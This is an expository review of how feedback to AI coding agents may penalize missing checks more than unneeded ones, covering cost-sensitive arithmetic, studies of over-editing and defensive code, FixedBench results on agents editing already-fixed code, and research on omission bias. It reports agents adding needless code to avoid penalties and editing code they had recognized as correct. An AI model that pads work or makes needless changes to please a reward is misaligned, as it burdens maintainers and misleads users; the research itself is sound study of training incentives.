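# Asymmetric penalties for omissions and additions in feedback to AI agents

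## How feedback can penalize missing and unneeded work unequally

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A person, another model or an automated test judges the finished work, and developers use these judgments to train the agent further. This feedback can penalize both omissions and unneeded additions. If it penalizes omissions more, by a margin that the actual harm does not justify, the agent may learn to fill its work with unnecessary checks, fallbacks and other precautions. Coding agents offer the best evidence, because researchers can remove a disputed line of code and see what breaks.

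A coding agent edits an existing body of code, called the repository. It produces a patch, which is a set of proposed changes. The patch is usually submitted as a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code. In code review, other developers or models read the proposal, comment on it, and approve it or ask for changes. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones.

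### One patch, two faults

Suppose an online shop stores its customers' phone numbers, and searches fail when a number contains spaces. A developer asks an agent for a function that removes them. Customers may leave the phone field blank, in which case the database holds a null, a marker for "no value" that the programming language Python writes as `None`. One agent submits this:

```python
def clean_phone(customer):
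    return customer.phone.replace(" ", "")
```

The function crashes for every customer without a phone number. Another agent submits a longer version:

```python
def clean_phone(customer):
    if customer is None:
        return ""
    if customer.phone is None:
        return ""
    return customer.phone.replace(" ", "")
```

This one handles the blank field. Its first `if` also checks whether the customer exists, but that check can never fail, because the only code that calls the function loads the customer first and stops with an error if there is none.

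The agent left out something the task needed in the short patch, an omission, and put in something the task did not need in the long one, an unneeded addition. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of the company's models, makes a similar distinction. It suggests telling the model to validate data only where it enters the system, from users or another company's service, and to trust the code inside.

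In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether an addition was needed. *AppForge* (2025), which tests whether models can build Android apps, shows code in which OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced a null search query with empty text and marked the line "defensive". Search queries come from users, so the check may well have been useful. Other cases are clearer. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in working functions so that they would know the minimal fix in advance. For one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, much of it input validation, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. They call this over-editing, which means making a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. The term is broader than unneeded addition because it also covers rewriting.

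When nobody knows the smallest repair, a rougher method is to undo one block of a patch at a time and rerun the task's tests, as Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) do in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* If the tests then fail, the block was needed. The method can misclassify needed code when the tests are incomplete. In the shop example, it would class the check for a blank phone number as unneeded unless some test includes a customer without a phone number. It marked a third of the code blocks in human developers' own patches as unneeded, which probably reflects incomplete tests at least as much as wasteful developers. Goel and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound.

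A spare check can do harm. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks they probed on one benchmark changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs. In the shop, if a later change breaks the step that loads customers, the spare check will return an empty phone number instead of letting the program crash and expose the fault.

Neither patch shows why its author wrote it that way. The second agent may have misread the calling code. Or it may have added the check to avoid a penalty for leaving something out, rather than because the task needed it. Additions made for that reason are called defensive elaboration. Both explanations can produce identical lines, so telling them apart requires changing the penalties and seeing whether the additions change too.

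In an informal post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described models as "mortally terrified of exceptions" (errors that interrupt a program), even in extremely unlikely cases, and asked for better rewards where exceptions occur. He blamed reinforcement learning, but said he did not know what the laboratories do and offered no evidence on the cause. Models could have learned the same habit by imitating cautious human code.

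### Where the penalties come from

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high rewards more likely. A penalty is a lower reward than the model would otherwise have received. For language models, most rewards come from three sources.

Human preference is the oldest of the three. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method of the same name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would favor. Finally, they train the first model to score well with the reward model. The penalty for a missing null check emerges from thousands of choices between answers and from whatever the raters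 happened to notice, because nobody specifies it directly.

Human raters are expensive, so developers increasingly use judge models, which are language models that score, rank or criticize another model's output against stated criteria. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists recurring biases in these judges, including sensitivity to an answer's length and position. A judge that favors longer answers could give the longer shop patch a slightly higher score because of its unneeded check.

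Tests can also provide feedback on code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer of the Qwen models turns ordinary pull requests into training tasks. An automated pipeline separates a merged pull request into the fix and the added tests, then restores the repository to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. An agent then attempts the fix, and its reward depends on whether its code passes the tests. Lambert calls this family of methods reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

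With a reward of this kind, the longer shop patch earns full marks. The shorter one does too, unless a test includes a blank phone number, in which case it fails. The tests may therefore penalize the omission but will not penalize the addition. More generally, the Qwen Team say that tests, judges and reward models are all proxies for what the user intended, and that training widens the gap between proxy and intention.

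### Detection rate times charge

These sources differ in which faults they detect and in how much they take off for them. The detection rate is the share of faults of one kind that a reviewer detects, where a "reviewer" can be a person, a model or a test suite. The deduction is how much a detected fault lowers the score or verdict. The expected penalty for a fault is the detection rate multiplied by the deduction. For example, a reviewer who considers unneeded code a serious fault but almost never detects it imposes hardly any penalty on it.

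Now consider an agent that does not know whether the task needs a certain check. It has read part of the repository and puts the probability at `p`. Write `d` for detection rate and `c` for charge, with the subscript `m` for an omission (something missing) and `a` for an unneeded addition. Leaving the check out brings a penalty only if the task needs it, so the expected penalty is `p d_m c_m`. Putting it in brings a penalty only if the task does not need it, and the expected penalty is `(1 − p) d_a c_a`. An agent that minimizes penalties adds the check when the second quantity is smaller than the first, which happens when

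```
p > d_a c_a / (d_a c_a + d_m c_m)
```

The formula is a version of one that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for programs that sort cases into two classes when the two kinds of mistake carry different penalties. Elkan points out that the choice between classes depends on a single number. Here that number is the ratio between the two expected penalties, so doubling both does not change the decision.

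Suppose a reviewer charges 10 points for an omission and 1 for an unneeded addition.

| Omissions noticed | Additions noticed | Expected penalty, omission | Expected penalty, addition | Agent adds the check when `p` exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |

The penalties are the same in every row, but the agent's best policy ranges from guarding against almost anything to skipping checks that have a two-in-five chance of being necessary. If 10 and 1 also measure the actual harm of an omission and an addition, a check with a 5% chance of being necessary should be left out, because the expected harm is 0.5 without it and 0.95 with it. Under the detection rates in the second row, the agent adds it anyway. It also adds every other check with a probability between 1.2% and 9.1%, and these checks are the defensive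 elaboration that the reviewer's blind spot produces. In the third row, the agent makes the opposite error and leaves out a check that has a 20% chance of being necessary and should be in the patch.

A reviewer who knew about the blind spot could correct for it by raising the penalty for each addition they notice. In the second row, raising that penalty from 1 to 8 would bring the threshold back to 9.1%. But the reviewer would need to know the detection rates, and few reviewers know them.

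If nothing ever lowers the score for an unneeded check, the threshold for adding one falls to zero, and any check with some chance of mattering is worth adding. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to exams. If a wrong answer loses 9 times as many points as a right one earns, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, but if wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. With test-based rewards, leaving out a check also goes unpenalized when no test covers the case, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer including the check or leaving it out.

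The formula so far assumes that the reviewer never objects to a fault that is not there. Suppose the reviewer in the second row sometimes demands a check that the task does not need, again with a penalty of 10 for leaving it out. Adding an unneeded check brings an average penalty of 0.1, while leaving it out brings an average penalty of 10 times the false-alarm rate. Once that rate passes 1%, the agent does better to add the check even when it is certain that the check is useless. As long as the reviewer seldom objects to needed checks, the best policy is to add every check the reviewer might ask for. Elkan describes the corresponding case for classifiers, where the best policy is to put everything in one class, whatever the evidence.

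This is the behavior that the feedback favors, but an agent may not end up with it. Training is imperfect, the agent may estimate `p` poorly, and some rewards take into account the time and computing power needed to write extra code. An agent can also learn to pad its work without calculating anything, because training will make padding more common if padded versions score slightly better over many thousands of attempts.

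### When the larger penalty is right

It can be fair for a reviewer to penalize an omission ten times as heavily as an unneeded addition, because a missing error check can do damage that an unneeded one probably would not. On June 12, 2025, much of Google Cloud went down. According to the company's incident report, quoted at length by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), a policy change containing blank fields had spread around the world within seconds. The program that read it lacked appropriate error handling, so it crashed repeatedly in every region when it hit a null pointer, a reference to a value that is not there. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar among the affected services, along with Spotify and parts of Cloudflare.

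Agents also make this kind of mistake. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) ran automated analysis on model-written changes to open-source projects and found places where the code would use a null pointer, including one in GPT-4o's code that could crash the program.

In code like Google's, a missing check might do a hundred times as much harm as an unneeded one, or far more. At a hundred to one, an agent should add any check with more than about a 1% chance of being needed, and nearly all the checks it adds near that threshold will be unneeded. So an unneeded addition doesn't by itself mean the feedback is flawed. Similarly, Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The loss from wrongly approving a payment grows with its size, and the harm from a missing check likewise depends on where the code runs. If an author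 will run a script once and watch it, a crash does little harm, and a 1% threshold would be far too low.

Here, feedback has a penalty asymmetry when the expected penalties for an omission and an addition differ by more than the actual harm justifies. In the second row of the table, the ratio of expected penalties is 80 to 1, which may be about right for a payment system. If the ratio of actual harm is 10 to 1, the feedback is skewed, even though the penalties the reviewer assigns match the harm exactly.

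Feedback could also penalize additions more than equally harmful omissions if the reviewer has omission bias. Psychologists have long studied this bias, which is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

### Why counting complaints does not settle it

One way to look for an asymmetry is to count review comments. If reviewers of a thousand patches complain 80 times that something is missing and 20 times that something is unneeded, they appear to care more about omissions.

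Suppose reviewers make 80 complaints about missing work and 20 about unneeded work. The agents may have committed 100 omissions and 200 unneeded additions, with reviewers noticing 80% of the omissions and 10% of the additions. Or they may have committed 100 omissions and 25 additions, with reviewers noticing 80% of both. The complaint counts are the same in both cases, but only in the first do reviewers notice additions less often than omissions. Some of the 80 complaints may also be false alarms. And the counts don't show how heavily each mistake was penalized, since one comment may block the pull request while another is a suggestion that the author can ignore.

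Training also makes the counts harder to interpret. An agent that has learned to over-protect its code omits little and adds a lot that isn't needed, so its reviewers will complain mostly about additions. Someone who saw only those complaints might conclude that reviewers punish additions too harshly, even though the agent learned this behavior from feedback that penalized omissions more than additions.

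A paired test can separate these quantities. Experimenters start with patches that experts have judged sound and make two flawed versions of each, one missing a check that the task needs and one with an added check that it doesn't need. Each reviewer sees one of the three versions, assigned at random, without knowing which it is. The share of reviewers who point out the planted fault, minus the share who raise the same objection to the sound version, estimates the detection rate. The average difference in score between the sound version and a flawed one estimates the whole expected penalty. To estimate only the penalty for a fault once it is noticed, it is safer to show the fault to a separate group and ask them to score the patch, because reviewers who find a fault unaided may also be the ones who take it most seriously.

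Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built much of this for another field, AI-written notes from recorded medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and a version without the flaw, and measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge setups, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. This is the reverse of the blind spot in the table's second row.

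Their figures also show why the clean twin matters. One setup flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 31.8% of the clean ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys with planted errors and made the same correction by subtracting false alarms on clean keys. The corrected detection rate was 0.30 for entries that did not belong and 0.09 for missing entries, and the second figure was not clearly different from zero.

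Making the twins takes a lot of work. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Code has the same problem, since deleting a null check from one function creates no omission if the function that calls it has the same check.

Even a perfect paired test measures only how heavily reviewers penalize missing and unneeded checks. Showing that those penalties are unjustified also requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does, which varies from program to program. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the same difficulty in exam scoring, where the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of an error, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For code, the practical approach is to choose one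 setting, estimate the harm of missing checks from outages and the harm of unneeded checks from review and maintenance time, and compare the ratio of the reviewers' penalties with the ratio of those harms.

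## How much unneeded work coding agents add

Researchers have measured how much unneeded work coding agents do on small repairs, tasks in whole repositories, and jobs where the right answer is to change nothing. Agents do unneeded work in all of these experiments, but whether they do more than human developers depends on the kind of task and the definition of "needed".

### Small repairs with a known fix

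Zhu and colleagues started from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python tasks with correct solutions and tests. They damaged each solution in one or two places, for instance by turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list position by one or altering a check for empty input, and kept only the problems whose tests then failed. The functions average about ten lines. No repair requires changing more than two lines, and half require changing only a single token (one name, number, operator or bracket).

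Each model received a description of the function and the damaged code, with a request to fix and complete it. To measure how far a repair overshoots, Zhu and colleagues count the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the code into the other, and divide by the token count of the longer version. Call this distance `d`. If `C` is the damaged code, `G` the known fix and `M` the model's repair, then

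```
excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

A repair as small as the known fix scores zero. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. If a model corrects that token and adds 50 tokens of input checks, it makes 51 changes and produces a 150-token function, so its distance is 51/150, or 0.34. The known fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01, so the model's excess is 0.33.

Across 50 settings (many models ran both with and without extended reasoning), the average excess among repairs that passed the tests was 0.195. If all of it were added code, a 100-token function would gain about 25 tokens, or two to three lines. Averages varied widely between settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning averaged 0.060 and GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 0.438. Under the same assumption, the first would add less than one line to the function and the second would make it about 80% longer.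 On the one-line bug where GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, some other models typically inserted two.

GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3 each repaired about 80% of the functions, but GPT-5.5 had an excess of 0.30 and Mistral Medium 3 an excess of 0.13, so skill at fixing bugs does not explain the difference. Legitimate alternative fixes do not explain most of the large excesses either. An annotator who checked 100 of the larger repairs found unnecessary edits in 82% of the clear cases.

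The setting probably encourages some of this. A model that sees one function and no calling code cannot find out whether bad input will arrive, and it could read "complete my function" as a request to do more than fix a bug. In addition, more than a fifth of the planted faults were in edge-case checks, so the damaged code drew attention to unusual inputs. But faults in list positions and slices (expressions that cut a piece out of a list) produced even more excess than faults in those checks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can take a one-token error of this kind as evidence that a safety check is missing. In the earlier formula, the bug would raise the model's estimate of `p`, the probability that the task needs the check.

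Still, the smallest fix is known here, and most models changed much more code than it required. They were able to change less, since asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by a third.

### Whole repositories, one block at a time

Goel and colleagues applied their undo-and-retest method to 7,660 successful runs on real projects. The runs came from 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all working through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Most of the runs (6,728) were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. The other 932 were on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are longer, span five programming languages and ask for new features.

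The researchers illustrate the procedure with a function that reads dates and crashes on empty text when it should return `None`. In their example, an agent's patch handles the empty text, but it also checks the input's type, logs debugging information and renames a variable. The researchers replay the agent's recorded edits to learn which step wrote each line, and split the patch into four blocks of neighboring changed lines. They then undo each block in turn, leaving the other three in place, and run the task's tests. The tests fail only when they undo the handling of empty text. Only one of the four blocks is needed, so the patch has a code necessity of 0.25. The score excludes changes to tests, documentation and comments.

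On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the task. The ratio is this high partly because the agent's count includes any tests it wrote, while the developer's count covers only the source patch. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. Counting only blocks of code, the median model changed less than the developer, with a ratio of 0.86.

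Goel and colleagues define extra edits as all changes to tests plus every other block of changes that wasn't needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and the rest were comments or formatting. Most of those tests don't seem wasteful, because when the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, against 46% for the tests those files already had. On DeepSWE, by contrast, 58% of the extra edits were code.

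On SWE-bench Verified, the average code necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers, so about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were lower but again close, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

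These averages understate how much unneeded code both agents and developers add. A patch with a single code block automatically scores 1, because undoing the block brings the original bug back, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. With blocks pooled across all patches, about 26% of the agents' blocks were unneeded by this test, compared with a third of the developers'.

Because the tests are incomplete, Goel and colleagues added a second check for the blocks that the tests did not need. A model reads the block and writes short scripts that call the affected code. The researchers run the scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If the developer's version behaves like the full patch, they count the block as needed after all. This rescued 35% of the agents' blocks and 84% of the developers', which reverses the comparison:

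| A code block counts as needed if... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the task's tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behavior in the way the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behavior in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The middle row favors the developers because it uses their patch as the standard. Any block of theirs that changes behavior counts as needed, but an agent's block counts only if it changes behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. When any change in behavior is enough, the agents again do slightly better. Every gap in the table is under five percentage points, and which group does better depends on how "needed" is defined, so the table is weak evidence that agents add more unneeded code than people do on ordinary repository issues.

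The share of unneeded blocks can also understate padding, because undoing a whole block can hide the padding inside it. If an agent added both checks from the phone number example to an existing function, they would sit next to each other and form one block. With a test for blank phone numbers in place, undoing the block would make that test fail, so the useless check would count as needed too. A pointless helper function can also count as needed, because undoing it alone leaves a call to a function that no longer exists. The share of unneeded blocks is therefore an upper bound only where the padding sits in blocks of its own.

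Models that solve more tasks do not leave less unneeded code. Goel and colleagues ranked models by code necessity and by resolve rate, the share of tasks a model solves, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if the orders were the same and −1 if they were opposite. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet 0.34. On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after an adjustment for which tasks each model had solved, made because stronger models might succeed on harder tasks that call for bigger patches. With only 17 models, the exact size of this correlation is uncertain.

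In the replayed runs, agents seem to have intended most of their unneeded code as part of the solution, rather than forgetting to remove it after debugging. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83% while writing what they presented as the fix, and another 11% while revising it after a test run or their own review. Only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or testing a hypothesis. Revisions were only slightly more wasteful than first fixes, with 29% of their code blocks unneeded against 25%. A judge model assigned these roles to the steps, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of a large sample.

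### How much of the surplus is defensive

Some unneeded code, such as a renamed variable or an extra plot label, doesn't protect against anything. Goel and colleagues found that 11% of the agents' code blocks that the tests did not need had no effect any script could detect. These were inert guards and duplicate checks, like the spare `if` in the phone number function. Another 45% changed the program's behavior where the developer's version did not. Some of those are probably protective too, but Goel and colleagues did not sort them by purpose.

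Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draw up categories of over-editing. They then froze the definitions and had GPT-5.5 label all 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 from five leading models. A repair could have several labels.

| Label | Share of the 530 repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | solved the task afresh instead of patching the code |
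| Contract drift | 34.7% | changed outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | added plotting or reporting extras |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | added backup resources or fixed data |

In one repair, GPT-5.5 only needed to correct a check so that a function would accept numbers written as text. It added code to parse JSON (a common data format), checks for infinite numbers, new labels on a plot, and separate handling for text, lists and single values.

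The 64% figure depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.5 wrote about 40% of the 530 repairs, and without them the defensive share falls to 53%. This implies that roughly 81% of GPT-5.5's bulky repairs were labelled defensive. The habit is common across the five models but especially strong in GPT-5.5. The labels seem fairly dependable, since five different models labelled a sample of 500 repairs and agreed well on every category except contract drift.

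The 530 repairs are also the extreme cases, about 6% of the 8,195 that passed. Zhu and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195. It found defensive additions in 0.1% of repairs no larger than the known fix, 34% of those with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, and 67% of the bulkiest group, slightly above the first count. Weighted by group size, this works out to defensive additions in about a quarter of all passing repairs.

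The figure is similar on repository tasks. In *Position*, which argues for designing coding agents around the people who use them, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' successful SWE-bench Verified patches with the developers' patches, excluding tests, new files and anything not written in Python. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Whenever an agent's patch was longer, two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the reasons. They cited overly defensive code in 20 to 30% of these patches, wordy implementation in around 60%, and changes beyond what the issue asked for in 50 to 65%.

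Even 20 to 30% may be too high. The judges were told to treat the developer's patch as minimal and optimal, and to call a check defensive if it handled a case that the developer had trusted not to occur. A useful check that the developer overlooked would therefore get the same label as a useless one. However, the labels show only whether a patch contains defensive code, not how much, so a patch with one spare null check counts the same as one with forty lines of validation.

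Protective code is a substantial part of the unneeded code, and in the worst repairs it is one of the two main parts, but much of what agents add is rewriting, wordiness and extra features. A theory that agents pad their work only to avoid penalties for omissions would have to explain those additions too. The labels describe only what the code does, so they cannot distinguish code added to avoid a penalty from code the agent mistakenly thought was needed.

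### When nothing needs changing

The cleanest way to test for unneeded work is to give an agent a task that needs no work. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does this with FixedBench, a benchmark built from 200 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agent receives the original bug report, but the developer's fix is already in the code. Stale reports like this are common in real projects, where people report the same bug twice or someone fixes it elsewhere. The agent could edit tests, comments and documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. The paper tested five models in the command-line agents made for them.

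The agents changed code that was already correct in 35 to 65% of cases. They could have discovered that it was correct, since the latest commit (a saved change in the project's history) contained the fix and the tests were ready to run. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and left the agents to set up the software themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 50% of cases instead of 65%. Adding a test that passed because of the fix raised Sonnet's figure to 73%. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini's figure went from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at the highest, which is within the margin of error.

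The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four versions and tried two of them on a companion task, where the code already contained a weaker model's faulty fix, so the agent still had work to do.

| Instruction | Correct code left alone: Sonnet 4.6 | Correct code left alone: GPT-5.4 mini | Faulty code left alone: Sonnet 4.6 | Faulty code left alone: GPT-5.4 mini |
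|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

The last instruction reduced unneeded edits, but it also made both agents leave code alone more often when the bug was still present. With this instruction, Sonnet solved 6% of the faulty-fix issues and GPT-5.4 mini 3%, compared with 9% and 5% when they saw only the bug report. In both rows with figures for the two tasks, the agents left faulty code alone slightly more often than correct code. The comparison is rough, because the faulty-fix task uses 150 harder issues, of which these agents solve only about a quarter even when they start from the original code. But it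 suggests that the instruction made the agents less willing to edit and did little to improve their ability to tell whether an edit was needed.

Gloaguen and colleagues also had a judge model read Sonnet's runs. When Sonnet was told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, in 79.5% of runs it recognized that the bug was already gone, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. When it also had the option of reporting that the bug was gone, the figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. So unless the instructions made it clear that doing nothing was acceptable, Sonnet edited the code in a fair number of runs even though it had recognized that there was nothing to fix. One would expect this of an agent that treats an empty patch as a failure. Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency an action bias and suspect that it comes from training tasks that always require a change, though they did not train a model to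 find out.

Perhaps few of the needless edits were precautions. The judge had a label for adding a fallback as "defense in depth", but the features that stood out in the runs with needless edits were fixes to similar problems that nobody had reported (87% of those runs) and edits that didn't change what the code did (47%).

A bug report asserts that something is wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) used a weaker prompt, which asked agents to review a pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced. Five of the pull requests were correct, and three Claude models worked on each one five times, for 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all of them and Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable removed the new feature entirely. The average change was between 8 and 22 lines.

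When a commercial checker reported no findings on the same pull requests, the agents made no edits in any of 75 runs. Wynter, whose company sells the checker, notes that the two groups also had different instructions, since the agents with the checker were told only to fix its findings. The difference in edits may therefore come more from the instructions than from the checker. When given comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic code review, Haiku and Sonnet each still edited the correct code in 12 of 15 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, and some of the edits may have been modest improvements, but the agents clearly tended to make changes rather than return a review with none.

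Outside code, the results vary more by agent. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on user documentation. Each agent received a code change or a reported gap and had to decide whether the documentation needed an update. In the main test set, 82 items needed an update and 35 did not. Individual agents correctly left the documentation alone in 29% to 86% of those 35 cases.

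The agents that edited most readily also missed the fewest necessary updates. GPT-5.5 made needless edits to 25 of the 35 items that needed no change and missed 3 of the 82 that needed work. Claude Opus 4.8 made 5 needless edits but missed 17 necessary ones. Both could clearly tell the two kinds of item apart, unlike the agents on FixedBench's faulty fixes, but they differed in how much evidence it took for them to edit. Which one is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Liu and colleagues note that a needless documentation edit takes up a maintainer's time, buries useful guidance and creates more work for translators.

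Although agents were quick to edit, their edits were often incomplete. In a separate audit of 1,267 documentation patches, Liu and colleagues found that 45.5% left a gap that would keep a reader from finishing the task, while only 6.1% contained invented content. In 30% of cases, the agent updated the first plausible page it found and left other affected pages out of date.

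## How people judge omissions, actions and extra precautions

Reviewers who penalize an agent's omissions more than its unneeded additions would go against omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful inaction. A reviewer with this bias should forgive a missing check more readily than an unneeded check that does the same damage. But the bias is moderate, and it weakens or reverses in some situations that resemble an agent's position. Other habits of judgment, which psychologists have mostly studied separately, lead people to favor extra precautions.

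### Vaccines and salad dressing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest overall death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. According to the summary in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), most people answered well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance would tolerate about 5 on average. The average reluctant participant would therefore refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a risk of 10. Some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine.

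Participants' reluctance to vaccinate dropped sharply when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. It grew when they learned that only a certain "risk group" could die from the vaccine and that no test could identify its members, although the overall risk was the same.

Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for omission bias in real decisions by mailing a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias also tended to resist the vaccine. The magazine's readers are not typical parents, and the correlation does not show which attitude came first.

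*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used simpler stories than the vaccine question, which is hard because it involves a child's death and several small probabilities. In one story, John, a club tennis player, faces the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it, and he hopes Ivan will eat it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both.

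The 57 students read the endings side by side and rated John's immorality from 0 to −100. In this story, 65% rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and one person rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or withholds what she saw. Here 68% rated the silence as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. Those who made a distinction rated the two endings about 28 points apart on average. Participants also acted as jurors in a lawsuit against John. Thirty-four would make him pay more for the recommendation, 14 would make him pay the same for both, and nobody would make him pay more for staying silent.

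Most participants who showed the bias said that John did more to cause the outcome when he spoke. When he stayed silent, one wrote, "he just lets it grow". Spranca and colleagues consider this a mistake, because John could have prevented the stomach ache in both endings. They think people learn to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, which is sensible in everyday life because omissions often come from ignorance and acts more often come from malice, but then apply the same rule when the intention is the same.

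The bias appears mostly when outcomes are bad. In another of their experiments, a runaway train rolls toward a group of workers, and a mechanic can switch it to a track with a different group. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train toward the larger group below letting it roll toward that group, and nobody ranked them the other way. When the train ended up heading for the smaller group, ten people preferred that the mechanic had switched it there and nine preferred that the mechanic had let it roll.

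A medical experiment in the same paper shows how much the bias counts when the stakes are plain. Forty-eight participants rated two options on a scale from −100 to 100. A patient had an infection that might cause brain damage, and a treatment would remove that danger but carried its own risk of brain damage. In half the cases the infection was the riskier of the two, and in the other half the treatment was. These are the average ratings for a physician's decision:

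| | 20% risk of brain damage | 15% risk of brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −38.0 | 62.9 |
| Treating | −51.5 | 53.4 |

Treating scored 10 to 14 points lower than doing nothing at the same risk. But choosing the riskier option lowered the score by about 100 points, whether that option was treatment or not. When doing nothing was riskier, participants still preferred it in 13% of comparisons. This experiment therefore suggests that if a reviewer can see that a missing check would do more harm than an unnecessary one, the difference in harm will affect their judgment far more than omission bias will.

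### Replications and effect sizes

Participants who see two endings side by side may look for a difference, so Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American adults who each read only one ending per story. They registered their plan in advance. Readers of the harmful action rated it more immoral than readers of the harmful omission did, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other, and awarded the victim more money, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations. With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen reader of the action would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the omission a little over 60% of the time.

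The readers also thought the actions were more intentional than the omissions, even though the stories stated what the characters wanted. Part of the bias may therefore come from readers guessing at the characters' motives.

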